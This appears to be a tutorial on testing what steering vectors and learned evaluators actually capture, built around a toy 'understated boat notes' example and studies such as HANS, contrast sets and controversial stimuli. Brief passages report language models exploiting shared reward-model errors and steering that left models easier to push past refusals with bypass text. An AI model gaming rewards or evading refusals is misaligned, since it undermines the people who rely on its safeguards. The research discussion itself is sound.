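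*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared judges that reason before answering with judges that answer directly. The reasoning judges did better on fixed test data, but the direct judges trained better language models in 7 of 8 matched comparisons. A third learned model evaluated the resulting language models, and the two kinds of judge had been trained differently, so the study doesn't establish why the ranking changed. It does show that accuracy on existing text is an unreliable guide to which evaluator will be more useful on text optimized to score well with it.

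Some evidence is more reassuring. In *MetaSteer* (2026), three judges from different companies used different parts of the scale for steered outputs but mostly agreed on how the steering methods ranked. But agreement doesn't show that a ranking is correct, since Fiedler's two judges also agreed on a wrong order.

### Checking the steered replies themselves

She can estimate the right side of the inequality by labelling a random sample of the steered replies. If the evaluator is wrong on 60% of a large set of replies, the chance that her labels agree with it on all ten replies in a sample is $0.4^{10}$, or about one in 10,000. She would therefore almost certainly find the error with ten replies, though she would miss it with a thousand boat notes.

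Such checks exist, but they are often small. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) relies on judges that earlier researchers had validated by having five people each rate 30 steered outputs. The judges' ratings correlated with people's about as well as people's ratings correlated with one another, but neither correlation was high (0.58 and 0.57).

In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), people compared 200 steered outputs with unsteered ones and judged which showed the target reasoning strategy more clearly. Judge models agreed with the human choices 82% of the time. If that rate holds for the rest of the outputs, then by the inequality, the measured share of outputs that steering improved could be off by up to 18 percentage points. Some of the 82% may also be chance agreement, because a judge that guesses between two options will often match the human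 choice. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that on one benchmark, a judge with 85% raw agreement has a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only about 0.48.

### Does a second evaluator help?

She might instead build another evaluator from the same texts and see whether the two agree. When two yes/no verdicts on a reply differ, exactly one of them is wrong, so

$$P(E_1 \neq E_2) \le P(E_1 \neq T) + P(E_2 \neq T)$$

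Suppose her length evaluator accepts 90 of the first vector's 100 replies, and a new evaluator, which tracks boats, accepts 10. The two must disagree on at least 80 replies, so at least one of them misjudges 40 or more. She learns this without labelling any replies, but she can't tell from the counts which evaluator to distrust, and in this case both are wrong.

Agreement between evaluators is much weaker evidence, because two evaluators that both track length would agree on every reply. A different kind of second evaluator, such as a judge model alongside a classifier, is more useful because its inductive biases are less likely to produce the same mistake. Retraining the same classifier with a new seed helps less. It might reveal that the cue the classifier learned depends on chance, but if length is by far the easiest cue, the classifier will probably learn it with every seed.

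Studies of judge panels show how much agreement can overstate the evidence. If $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of $n$ judges, the panel is worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), $\bar\rho$ was 0.36 for 21 combinations of model and prompt, which makes them worth about 2.6. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine of its judges were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, or 51 cases, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

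*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found that judges differing only in their training seed make similar errors. Two such judges had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The errors in her own panel could well be more correlated than these, because its judges all work from the same ambiguous notes.

Eisenstein and colleagues also tested whether combining five reward models protects against their individual errors. It helped, especially when the five came from separate initial training runs, but language models still learned to exploit errors that all five shared. For example, a summariser trained for factual accuracy began to write summaries that were too short, and none of the five reward models penalised them for it.

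## Which test inputs outside the examples show what was learned?

Evaluators built from the same notes can share a mistake, so the woman needs texts on which a mistaken evaluator would differ from a sound one. She lists the attributes that her examples share, then writes texts that have some of those attributes but not others. Tone, length and topic, with two values each, give eight kinds of text, and her original twelve texts cover only two of them.

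### Eight kinds of text for the evaluator

She writes several texts of each kind and runs the evaluator on them. The table gives the verdicts that four concepts predict. The last column has the scores of the toy classifier from earlier, which accepts any text that scores above zero. It adds 8 points if a text is understated and subtracts 8 if it isn't, does the same for shortness, and adds or subtracts 32 for boats. (Each number is the classifier's weight for the attribute, 10, 4 or 16, times half the difference between the exemplars and the contrast examples, which was 1.6, 4 and 4.)

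| Text | Understated | Short | About boats | Understated and about boats | Toy classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new boat note | yes | yes | yes | yes | +48 |
| "The oven caught fire. We had salad." | yes | yes | no | no | −16 |
| A calm four-page account of a sinking | yes | no | yes | yes | +32 |
| The calm letter about the boiler | yes | no | no | no | −32 |
| The message about the mast | no | yes | yes | no | +32 |
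| The telegram about the exploding boiler | no | yes | no | no | −32 |
| The ecstatic regatta report | no | no | yes | no | +16 |
| The rave about the wedding cake | no | no | no | no | −48 |

The classifier accepts the four kinds of text about boats and rejects the rest, so its verdicts match "about boats" exactly. Its scores contain more information. The effect of an attribute $k$ is the average score of the four kinds that have it, minus the average of the four that don't:

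$$\text{effect}_k = \bar s_{\text{with } k} - \bar s_{\text{without } k}$$

For boats this is $32 - (-32) = 64$, and for understatement and shortness it is $8 - (-8) = 16$ each. The measured concept is therefore about two thirds boats, with the rest split equally between understatement and shortness.

These averages can hide how attributes combine. If yes counts as 1, an evaluator that accepts only understated texts about boats has an average effect of 0.5 for each attribute. So does an evaluator that gives half a point for each attribute. But the second evaluator gives the calm letter half a point and the first gives it nothing, so she should look at the scores for all eight kinds as well as the averages.

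In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) used a crossed design of this sort to test linear classifiers that read a language model's activations. In one experiment, the classifiers learned to tell whether a restaurant review was positive about the service, from training data in which the reviewer's opinions of the service and the food matched 90% of the time. Klein then tested them on reviews in which a person had rewritten only the opinion of the food. Among classifiers for Qwen2.5-7B that were statistically equivalent in accuracy, this change moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. For Gemma-2-9B, the range was 25% to 63%.

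A small example explains how accuracy can miss this. Let $T$ be 1 if the service was good and 0 if it was bad, let $N$ be the same for the food, and compare the scores

$$s_1 = T \qquad \text{and} \qquad s_2 = T + 0.8\,N$$

$s_2$ gives 0.8 to a review with bad service and good food, and 1 to a review with good service and bad food. Like the other score, it ranks every review with good service above every review with bad service, so both are perfect by that measure. But $s_2$ depends on the food almost as much as on the service.

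The training data caused most of the problem. In ordinary product reviews, words such as "I" and "my" are unrelated to whether the review is negative. When Klein trained the equivalent Qwen classifiers on reviews chosen so that first-person words and negativity were correlated, adding or removing a first-person reference moved the negativity score by 11% to 22% of the gap between the classes. With balanced training data, the score shifted little on net. On the restaurant reviews, though, rewriting the food opinion still moved individual scores noticeably up or down.

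Klein also chose between classifiers by their accuracy on texts where the two attributes disagree. For service and food in Qwen, this reduced the effect of the food from 69% of the gap to 54% and barely lowered ordinary accuracy. Such texts can help the woman choose an evaluator, but the best candidate may still be poor if all of them learned from the same lopsided examples.

### Long requests for the vector

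She has to test a steering vector by what the model writes, because the vector doesn't score texts. Her requests should leave room for each attribute to appear. If she asks for a two-page report on the school play, the unsteered model will probably write something long and mildly enthusiastic that doesn't mention boats. Understatement, brevity or a mention of a harbour would then be easy to notice in the steered model's report.

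She needs a separate measure for each attribute, because her evaluator may respond to all three. To measure length, she can count words. To find mentions of boats, she can search for nautical terms and skim the replies. For tone, she can ask a person or a judge model to rate how understated each reply is. She should first check that rater on the eight kinds of text, where neither length nor topic predicts tone.

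| Steered concept | Understatement | Length | Boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understated | rises | about the same | absent |
| Short | about the same | falls | absent |
| About boats | about the same | about the same | appear |
| A mixture of the three | rises | falls | appear |
| Understated, but only when the request is about boats | about the same | about the same | absent |

The last row would also describe a vector that does nothing, so she should add some requests for long texts about boats.

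Each test compares steered replies with unsteered replies to the same requests. Steering with a random vector of the same magnitude is a useful second comparison, because any strong steering can shorten or garble a reply. Understated prose may also be naturally shorter. If asking the unsteered model for understatement shortens its replies by 10%, a 10% drop under steering doesn't indicate that the vector encodes brevity as well as understatement.

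Incidental attributes of the examples appear in steered text. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) made vectors from prompts that showed a model how to give the opposite of a word. Some prompts were in French and some were multiple-choice questions. The researchers added the vectors while the model read an English prompt that mixed opposites with translations into French. With function vectors, the model sometimes produced the French word for the opposite, or multiple-choice formatting. Vectors from attention heads that respond to the concept regardless of format had fewer of these side effects but steered less strongly.

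How many replies does she need? Suppose raters call 50% of the unsteered replies understated, and she wants to detect a rise to 70%. With $p_1 = 0.5$, $p_2 = 0.7$ and their average $\bar p = 0.6$, the usual formula for the number of replies per condition is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx 93$$

With 93 replies per condition, the test has 80% power, meaning that if the true rates are 50% and 70%, four tests out of five will find a significant difference at the 5% level. Detecting a rise from 50% to 90% would take only about 20 replies per condition, while a rise to 60% would take nearly 390. If she tests three attributes and uses a stricter significance level to account for the extra tests, she needs about 125 replies per condition instead of 93. The replies should answer different requests, because results from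 93 reports on the same school play would mostly apply to that play.

A test of this size can miss small effects. With 93 replies per condition and rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, so finding "no significant change" in tone does not rule out a moderate one. A change in how often boats appear is easier to detect, because the unsteered replies contain almost none. If steering put boats into 10% of replies, the chance of seeing none in 93 would be less than one in 10,000.

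### A cat with the skin of an elephant

The best-known test of this kind comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), which tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard image classifiers, recognise objects by shape or by texture. In ordinary photographs, shape and texture point to the same answer, since a cat has both the outline and the fur of a cat. The researchers therefore made 1,280 images in 16 categories that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin.

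Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, and ResNet-50, a widely used network, chose it 22.1% of the time. The researchers then trained the same kind of network on images whose textures they had replaced with the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the object. This network chose the shape 81% of the time. The original network was evidently capable of using shape, and followed texture because its training data allowed it to.

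Before making the conflict images, Geirhos and colleagues checked that all four of their networks recognised every source picture. This ruled out an unclear original photograph as the reason a network ignored a cat's shape. But one or both cues could still have been lost in the mixing, and the researchers noted that many of the finished images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

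In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that the share of shape answers does not show how often a network recognises either cue. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same 80% as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. When they let CNNs use all their usual labels on the conflict images, average accuracy was 4% for shape and 21% for texture. On new pictures that presented each cue cleanly, the averages were 46% and 63%. The networks were still more accurate on texture, but by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 5.

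The placement of the texture also affects the results. In the original images, the texture covered the background as well as the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed it from the background, which raised ordinary networks' scores on the shape measure about as much as training on stylised images had raised scores on the original test.

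*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferring a cue when cues conflict is different from relying on it. The researchers weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, but only 28% when shuffling small tiles of the image destroyed local shape. A version with modern training kept 62% after the same shuffling.

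The comparison isn't quite even, because by the researchers' own measures, a nearly identical filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. This may partly explain why losing texture seemed to matter so little. The method is still useful alongside conflict images, which can't reveal that a network depends on something other than the two cues in conflict.

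*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard image encoders still mostly followed texture on a new set of images whose shape and texture conflict, while encoders trained with guidance from language relied much more on shape.

For the boat notes, Kim's criticism means the woman should report acceptance rates for each kind of text as well as the share of conflicts decided by tone. An evaluator could strongly favor tone among the few texts it accepts and still be useless because it rejects nearly everything unfamiliar.

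### HANS and contrast sets

Language researchers had the same problem with classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that such classifiers used three shortcuts. The broadest was to assume that a sentence follows from any sentence that contains all its words. The other two applied only when those words formed an unbroken run or a complete grammatical unit in the containing sentence.

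MNLI, the usual training collection, gave a classifier little evidence against the word-overlap shortcut. It contained 2,158 examples that supported the shortcut and 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of the 261, the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier could handle those by adding a rule about negation to the shortcut.

McCoy and colleagues built a dataset called HANS to test for the shortcuts. The sentence swaps on which the 100 training runs of BERT later differed came from this dataset. For each shortcut, they wrote five sentence templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. They needed both kinds because a classifier that always answered "doesn't follow" would have got a perfect score if every example had contradicted the shortcut.

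Four classifiers did well on ordinary MNLI test data. On HANS, they were nearly always right when the shortcut gave the right answer, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% when it didn't, even though guessing would have given 50%. A score far below chance is more informative than one near it, because it means the classifier follows a definite rule other than the intended one.

This remains true of small classifiers. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT with ordinary training scores 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5%, with wide variation between runs, on the HANS examples where word overlap suggests the wrong answer. BERT is an old model, but Liu and colleagues built their style classifiers on RoBERTa, a close relative.

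HANS consists of new sentences made from templates, but test inputs can also be made by editing existing texts. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had specialists make small changes to items from ten test sets, usually so that the right answer changed. In one film review, changing "gags are copious" to "gags are hilarious", along with other edits, turned a negative review into a positive one. The rest of the text stayed the same, including any incidental cues.

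Model scores were lower on the edited versions of all ten test sets, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. The researchers also measured consistency, the share of original items for which a model got both the original and every edited version right. For film reviews, accuracy was 93.8% on the originals and 84.2% on the edited versions, and consistency was 77.8%. On one test of grammar, consistency was only 17.3%. The edited items weren't simply harder, since people who hadn't written the edits answered both versions of four test sets and their scores fell by only 0.4 to 6.8 points.

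The woman could edit her calm letter so that only the tone changes, and do the same with several other texts. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) explains that a model that gets only one text in each pair right scores 50% for accuracy but 0% for consistency. An evaluator that tracks length gets these scores because it gives both versions the same verdict. An evaluator that guesses at random also has 50% accuracy, but its consistency is about 25% because it sometimes gets both versions right. Consistency therefore distinguishes an evaluator with the wrong concept from one with no concept, which accuracy on these pairs can't do.

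Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have "solely negative predictive power". A failure shows that the model's concept differs from the intended one, but success on a limited set of edits can't show that the two agree everywhere. The same limit applies to testing on the eight kinds of text.

### Steering away from the training examples

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested steering on inputs that differed from the training examples in a relevant way. They compared five methods in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. One aim of the steering was to make a model answer from a passage supplied with the question, even when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training.

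Some positive examples had a question with an altered passage and the altered answer, and others had a question with no passage and the original answer. Both "answer from a relevant passage" and "answer from whatever text comes with the question" fit these examples. The two rules call for different answers when the passage is on a related subject but doesn't answer the question. The table gives the percentage of right answers before and after steering with a difference in means.

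| Model | Passage with the altered answer | No passage | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 35 → 52 | 49 → 48 | 46 → 25 |
| Qwen 7B | 55 → 80 | 42 → 40 | 25 → 4 |
| Llama 3B | 52 → 62 | 32 → 27 | 22 → 4 |
| Gemma 2B | 55 → 69 | 18 → 20 | 14 → 1 |

The first two columns suggest that the vector works and does little harm. The last column is consistent with the vector having learned the broader concept, "whatever text comes with the question". The other four methods had the same problem, losing 10 to 25 points on irrelevant passages. General confusion is a less likely cause, since accuracy without a passage hardly changed.

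The study's other aim was to stop models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. Here the target effect mostly held out of distribution. Steering with a difference in means raised compliance by 15 to 34 points on harmless requests from a different collection. The models still refused plainly harmful requests about as often as before. But when the harmful requests came with text designed to get around refusals, every method made the models less safe, by 5 to 30 points. Goyal and Daumé found that this text moves the activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones, which probably explains why the vector affects both.

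Whether a vector "generalises" depends on how the test inputs differ from the examples. Tan and colleagues' prompt changes, for instance, couldn't reveal a confound in the questions. Tests on unrelated tasks can also miss a confound. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* notes that a bias towards answering "contradiction" can't appear on trivia questions, because none of them has that answer.

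The paper recommends finding related tasks on which the unsteered model is at least 95% accurate, applying the vector to all of them, and checking whether any new wrong answers are the label that the vector might favour. The model must already be good at the task because the test looks for damage to that ability. Qwen's accuracy on the entailment questions was only 45.2% before steering and rose to 74.2%, so those questions couldn't show much about that vector.

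### When the vector seems to do nothing

If the report on the school play is still as cheerful as before, the vector may have learned the wrong concept, or it may be too weak. Braun lists steering strength among the possible reasons for unreliable steering. Too little strength leaves the property unchanged, too much has unintended effects, and the right amount may vary between inputs.

She therefore needs positive controls, cases in which the effect should appear if the test can detect it. To check the measure, she prompts the unsteered model for an understated report on the play. If the tone ratings don't rise, the ratings or the requests are at fault, and she can't conclude anything about the vector from the test. To check the vector, she applies it at the same strength to boating requests, where it ought to work.

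| Understatement rises when she asks for it in words | Rises with the vector on boating requests | Rises with the vector on other requests | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | any result | no | the test can't detect understatement here |
| yes | no | no | the vector is too weak, or contains little understatement |
| yes | yes | no | the effect depends on boats, or needs a stronger push elsewhere |
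| yes | yes | yes | the vector steers towards understatement beyond boats |

She can separate the remaining alternatives in the middle rows by raising the multiplier in steps until the text begins to break down. If replies get shorter and mention boats more often while the tone stays cheerful, weak steering isn't a good explanation for the missing understatement. If understatement appears before the text breaks down, the vector contained it, though perhaps not enough to be useful.

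Similarly, an evaluator may ignore tone only where the tone is faint. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) addresses this problem by first measuring how accurately a model reads each cue alone. It uses the errors to calculate how much weight an ideal observer would give each cue when the two disagree slightly, then compares those weights with the model's. The woman could do a rough version with pairs of texts that differ only in tone, only in length or only in topic, making each difference about equally obvious to a reader.

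### Attributes that nobody listed

The eight kinds of text test three attributes, but the notes may share others, such as reporting bad news or omitting "I" at the start of sentences. Klein likewise does not address attributes beyond those the study named.

Testing every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical, because ten attributes make 1,024 kinds of text. A balanced selection can be much smaller if the attributes' effects simply add up. For three attributes, the boat note, the calm letter, the boiler telegram and the regatta report are enough. Each attribute is present in two of these texts and absent from the other two, and the other attributes are balanced within each pair. Statisticians have designs that separate up to 11 attributes with 12 kinds of text. However, such small selections make combinations of attributes hard to tell apart. For example, the boat note is the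 only one of the four texts that is understated and short, and also the only one that is understated and about boats.

The best precaution against attributes she hasn't thought of is to have different people write the texts, with good and bad news in every kind, so that an unlisted attribute is less likely to correlate with tone. Large differences between texts of the same kind would then be a warning that something else affects the score. She might find out what it is by comparing the highest- and lowest-scoring texts. There are also automatic methods, such as *UNMASK*, which searches for shortcuts nobody has listed. When researchers used its results to correct BERT's training, accuracy on the difficult HANS examples varied a lot between runs but rose from 9.5% to 54.3%, which is still close to guessing.

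### Texts that nobody would write

Some combinations are unnatural. In one of the conflict images, Kim and colleagues couldn't make out the shape of a keyboard under the texture of an elephant. A text can fail similarly. Understatement consists partly of leaving things out, so four understated pages about a sinking may just be dull. If the evaluator gives those pages a low score, the score may correctly reflect their tone, or it may reflect how odd they are.

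Researchers have several ways to control for oddness in test inputs. McCoy and colleagues used only nouns and verbs that make sense together, which ruled out sentences in which a book reads a student. Klein made placebo edits, which swap neutral words for synonyms, and found that they typically moved scores by only 1% to 6% of the gap between classes. Without such a comparison, one can't tell whether a score moved because the attribute changed or simply because the text was edited.

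Even careful edits often change more than they should. Klein's edits were accepted only if two judge models agreed that nothing but the intended attribute had changed. The judges accepted 93% of the edits that changed a person's gender, but only 41% of those that changed the opinion of the food. Some of the rejections may have been wrong, since the judges often disagreed with each other. The judges also accepted some faulty edits. When language models reviewed the accepted edits that added or removed a negation, they rated 12% to 22% as damaged or as having changed the opinion, its strength or a fact.

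The woman should therefore ask a few people to rate the tone of her texts without telling them which attribute she meant to change. Using a language model instead is risky. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) points out that the models that check a test are closely related to the models that take it. The checking models may discard the texts that models and people judge differently.

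If her raters reject every long text that she meant to be understated, she can try moderate lengths, where length and understatement conflict less. If that fails too, she can't distinguish "understated" from "understated and short" by testing. But if nobody can write a long understated text, the distinction will matter very little to what her assistant writes.

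## How can the most telling examples be found?

The woman can write and judge only a limited number of texts, so it matters which ones she tries first. If she thinks her evaluator tracks understatement, a natural test is to give it a few more notes from her friend. It will probably accept them, but it would also accept them if it tracked shortness or boats. A well-known psychology experiment suggests that most people would find the acceptance reassuring anyway.

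### The 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. To work out the rule, each student wrote down other sets of three numbers, and Wason said whether each set followed it. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

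Six students were right the first time they announced a rule. Another 22 first announced a wrong rule, most often that the numbers went up in twos, and one never announced anything. One student tried 1, 3, 5, then 16, 18, 20, then 99, 101, 103. All three sets fit the rule, so she announced that the rule was to keep adding two. She was wrong, and she gave up after 45 minutes.

Her sets were bound to conform to the true rule, because numbers that go up in twos are always in increasing order. She needed a set such as 1, 4, 9, which another student eventually tried. It conforms even though its steps are unequal, so it eliminates "add two". Trying 6, 4, 2 would not have helped, since both rules exclude it. As Wason explains, only an example that conforms to the true rule but breaks the suspected one can eliminate a rule that is too narrow. The students who were right first time had tried eight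 sets on average, compared with 3.7 for those who were wrong, and far more of their sets conflicted with an idea they had written down.

*Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) showed that whether people should test cases they expect to fail depends on how the suspected rule relates to the true one. The table applies this analysis to an evaluator for understatement, assuming that understated texts never contain exclamation marks.

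| What the evaluator tracks | Compared with "understated" | Can texts it accepts expose the error? | Can texts it rejects expose the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understated and about boats | narrower | no | yes |
| Short | overlaps | yes | yes |
| Free of exclamation marks | broader | yes | no |

The woman doesn't know which row she is in, but she can still estimate which kind of test is more likely to find a mistake. Suppose that a share $p$ of all the texts she might test are understated, and that the evaluator accepts the same share. It must then wrongly accept as many texts as it wrongly rejects. If $z_+$ is the error rate among accepted texts and $z_-$ is the error rate among rejected ones,

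$$p\,z_+ = (1-p)\,z_- \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{z_+}{z_-} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

If one text in ten is understated, an accepted text is nine times as likely to expose an error as a rejected one. Klayman and Ha therefore consider it sensible to test cases that one expects to fit, at least when the property is fairly rare. Wason designed his task so that this strategy would fail.

But the calculation assumes that she draws from everything the evaluator accepts. More boat notes are a narrow selection of those texts, and all her candidate concepts fit them. If the evaluator tracks boats, it also accepts the ecstatic regatta report, which would expose the error.

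Klayman and Ha also describe a version of the task that people found much easier. The experimenter called increasing sets "DAX" and all other sets "MED", instead of saying yes or no. People then treated DAX and MED as two rules and looked for examples of each. Similarly, if the woman thought of gushing as a kind of writing with its own examples, she might think sooner of testing a gushing note about a boat.

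### Questions that split the candidates

If she can list the rival concepts, she can work out how much each text would tell her. Seven sets of required attributes fit her original twelve texts. For any new text, some of the seven accept it and the rest reject it, and her verdict eliminates one group or the other. If the seven are equally likely and a share $q$ of them accept the text, her verdict provides this much information, in bits:

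$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

| Text | Candidates that accept it | Candidates that reject it | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another boat note | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| "The oven caught fire. We had salad." | 3 | 4 | 0.99 |
| The calm letter about the boiler | 1 | 6 | 0.59 |
| Another long rave about a cake | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The note about the oven is understated and short but not about boats. It fits the candidates "understated", "short" and the combination of the two. If she accepts the note, boats aren't a requirement, and if she rejects it, they are. Her answer on the calm four-page account of a sinking shows whether shortness is a requirement, and her answer on the message about the mast shows whether understatement is. Three questions are always enough to identify the concept, but two are not always enough, because two yes/no answers have only four combinations, too few to distinguish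 all the candidates.

If the exemplars shared ten attributes, ten questions would be enough to identify the right candidate out of 1,023. So few questions are enough because the hypothesis class is narrow. If any yes/no rule were possible, each verdict would apply to only one kind of text, and she would need six questions for three attributes and 1,022 for ten.

The best question also depends on how plausible each candidate is. Suppose that "understated" has a probability of one half and the other six candidates share the rest equally. The calm letter now provides a full bit, because she is as likely to accept it as to reject it, while the oven note provides 0.92. It makes sense to start with the letter, since a yes would leave "understated" as the only candidate.

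With so few questions, one mistake can lead to the wrong concept. If she rejects the oven note because she finds it dull, the procedure ends with "texts about boats" as her concept, and no later question corrects the error. If she answers wrongly one time in ten, all three answers are right only 73% of the time. Using three texts for each question and taking the majority answer raises this to about 92%, if her mistakes are independent.

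She also can't use the questions to find a concept that isn't on the list. If she wanted understatement except about deaths, she would still end up with "understated", because none of the three questions involves a death.

### When the learner asks and when the teacher chooses

No one can list all the concepts that a neural network might have learned, but a researcher can use a sample of them instead. In query by committee, a researcher trains several learners on the same examples and looks for the input on which their answers are most evenly divided. A person labels that input, and the researcher adds it to the examples and trains the learners again. This is a form of active learning, in which the learner's uncertainty determines which inputs a person labels.

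The committee has to include competing interpretations of the concept, so its members should be of different kinds, just as a second evaluator should differ in kind from the first. If every member has learned to recognise shortness, they will agree about the calm letter and she will not be asked to judge it.

A teacher who already knows the target can convey it with fewer examples than a learner would need to find it by asking questions. A teaching set is a smallest set of labelled examples that leaves only the target in the version space. After the woman's twelve texts, the calm letter alone is a teaching set for "understated". A target with two requirements needs three further examples. For "understated and short", these could be the oven note, labelled yes, and the calm letter and the boiler telegram, both labelled no. The target with all three requirements also needs three examples. The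 average over the seven concepts is 2.1 examples, compared with 2.9 for the best sequence of questions.

The woman recognises the target when she sees it, but to construct a teaching set, she also has to know what else the learner might be considering. She would only think to add a long letter if she had noticed that all her notes were short, and then she would probably have chosen better examples to begin with. Answering a question doesn't require this, because she only has to say whether she likes the letter. So a search based on disagreement is most useful for confounds she hasn't noticed.

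### Controversial stimuli

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) took this idea further in *Controversial Stimuli* by creating images that make models disagree. They wanted to know which of several image classifiers works most like human vision. Ordinary test images are little help, because accurate classifiers agree on most of them, sometimes for the wrong reasons. The authors give the example of a network that tells pets from wild animals by the camera used, since owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wildlife with better equipment. The network could score well on photographs from the usual sources while ignoring the animal.

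A controversial stimulus is an input that gets clearly different responses from two or more models. To make one, Golan and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the image in small steps until, say, one network saw a 7 and another saw a 3. For two yes/no evaluators $A$ and $B$, their measure of controversy comes down to

$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(x),\; 1 - p_B(x)\,\}$$

where $p_A(x)$ and $p_B(x)$ are the probabilities that each assigns to "yes". If $A$ gives a text 0.95 and $B$ gives it 0.10, the score is 0.90. If both give it 0.95, the score is 0.05. Taking the minimum means that both evaluators have to be confident. They describe this as a simple substitute for the ideal approach, which would choose the image whose human verdict is expected to reduce uncertainty about the models the most. That is hard to calculate for large networks without strong assumptions.

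People then judge the image. Their answer can't agree with both models, so it counts against at least one of them. Thirty people viewed 720 controversial images made for nine models of handwritten digits, along with 100 ordinary digits, and rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present. They could give every digit a low rating. Images made for two standard classifiers, which learn only to tell the digits apart, usually looked meaningless to people. The model that best predicted people's ratings had instead learned what images of each digit look like, but even it didn't fully explain them.

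*Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (Golan, Guo and colleagues, 2022), a later study of faces, shows the advantage over ordinary test sets most clearly. It compared six networks with the same architecture but different training. Some were trained to identify faces, for example, and one was trained to recover the settings of the 3D face model that had generated a picture. In each trial, people arranged six pairs of faces by how different the two faces in a pair looked, and the researchers checked how well each network predicted the arrangement.

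They used three sets of faces, with 30 people rating each. One set was random, one covered an even range of differences, and the third was optimised to make the networks' predictions differ. No network did significantly better than all the others on either of the first two sets. On the third, the network trained to recover the settings did significantly better than the other five, and a second optimised set gave the same result. The earlier ties occurred because all the networks came close to the best possible score. Careless rating doesn't explain them, since people's judgments of the evenly spaced faces were very consistent. The winning network had an advantage, though, because it had trained on faces from the same generator that produced the test faces.

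### Four models that agreed with people half the time

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used the method on four classifiers of everyday objects. All four had gone through adversarial training, which makes a classifier's answers stable when someone slightly alters an image to fool it. Earlier evidence had suggested that such classifiers process images more as people do.

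The researchers made 1,008 images, each of which led two of the classifiers to different answers. Sixty people chose between those two answers, ten per image. Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images designed around it. A person's choice matched the majority choice of the image's other viewers at least 85% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed on an image, the classifiers matched their choice only about half the time.

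The average match rate over the four classifiers had to be 50%, because each choice matches one of the two classifiers being compared and contradicts the other. But the matches could have been divided unevenly among the four. In simulations where people's choices followed one of the classifiers, that classifier's match rate was 85.5% to 87.9%. So if any of the four had boundaries roughly where people put them, it would have stood out, and none did.

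The same classifiers agreed with people much more often, between 64.6% and 72.0% of the time, on images designed to make the other models disagree. Another 17 robust classifiers, which were not used to make the images, averaged 67.3%. Two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. A classifier's agreement with people therefore depends heavily on whether the images target its own mistakes. None of these figures measures how often it would agree with people on ordinary photographs. The face study likewise treats a score on controversial images as a way to compare models, not as an absolute benchmark.

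### Disputed texts for a steering vector

The woman could use the same approach to check her vector against her evaluator. She would need to turn the vector into a classifier, which is simple. If $m$ is the point halfway between the average activations of the exemplars and the contrast examples, the score

$$s_v(x) = v \cdot \big(a(x) - m\big)$$

is positive for texts that lie on the exemplars' side. She would then search for texts on which this classifier and her evaluator disagree, and judge those texts herself. This is a proposal, since the experiments above compared image classifiers and not steering vectors.

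The toy example shows what might happen. Her vector was $(1.6, 4, 4)$ for understatement, shortness and boats. The eight kinds of text she wrote to test the evaluator score as follows.

| Text | Understated | Vector's classifier | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new boat note | yes | +17.3 | +48 |
| The note about the oven | yes | +1.3 | −16 |
| The calm account of a sinking | yes | +1.3 | +32 |
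| The calm letter about the boiler | yes | −14.7 | −32 |
| The message about the mast | no | +14.7 | +32 |
| The telegram about the exploding boiler | no | −1.3 | −32 |
| The ecstatic regatta report | no | −1.3 | +16 |
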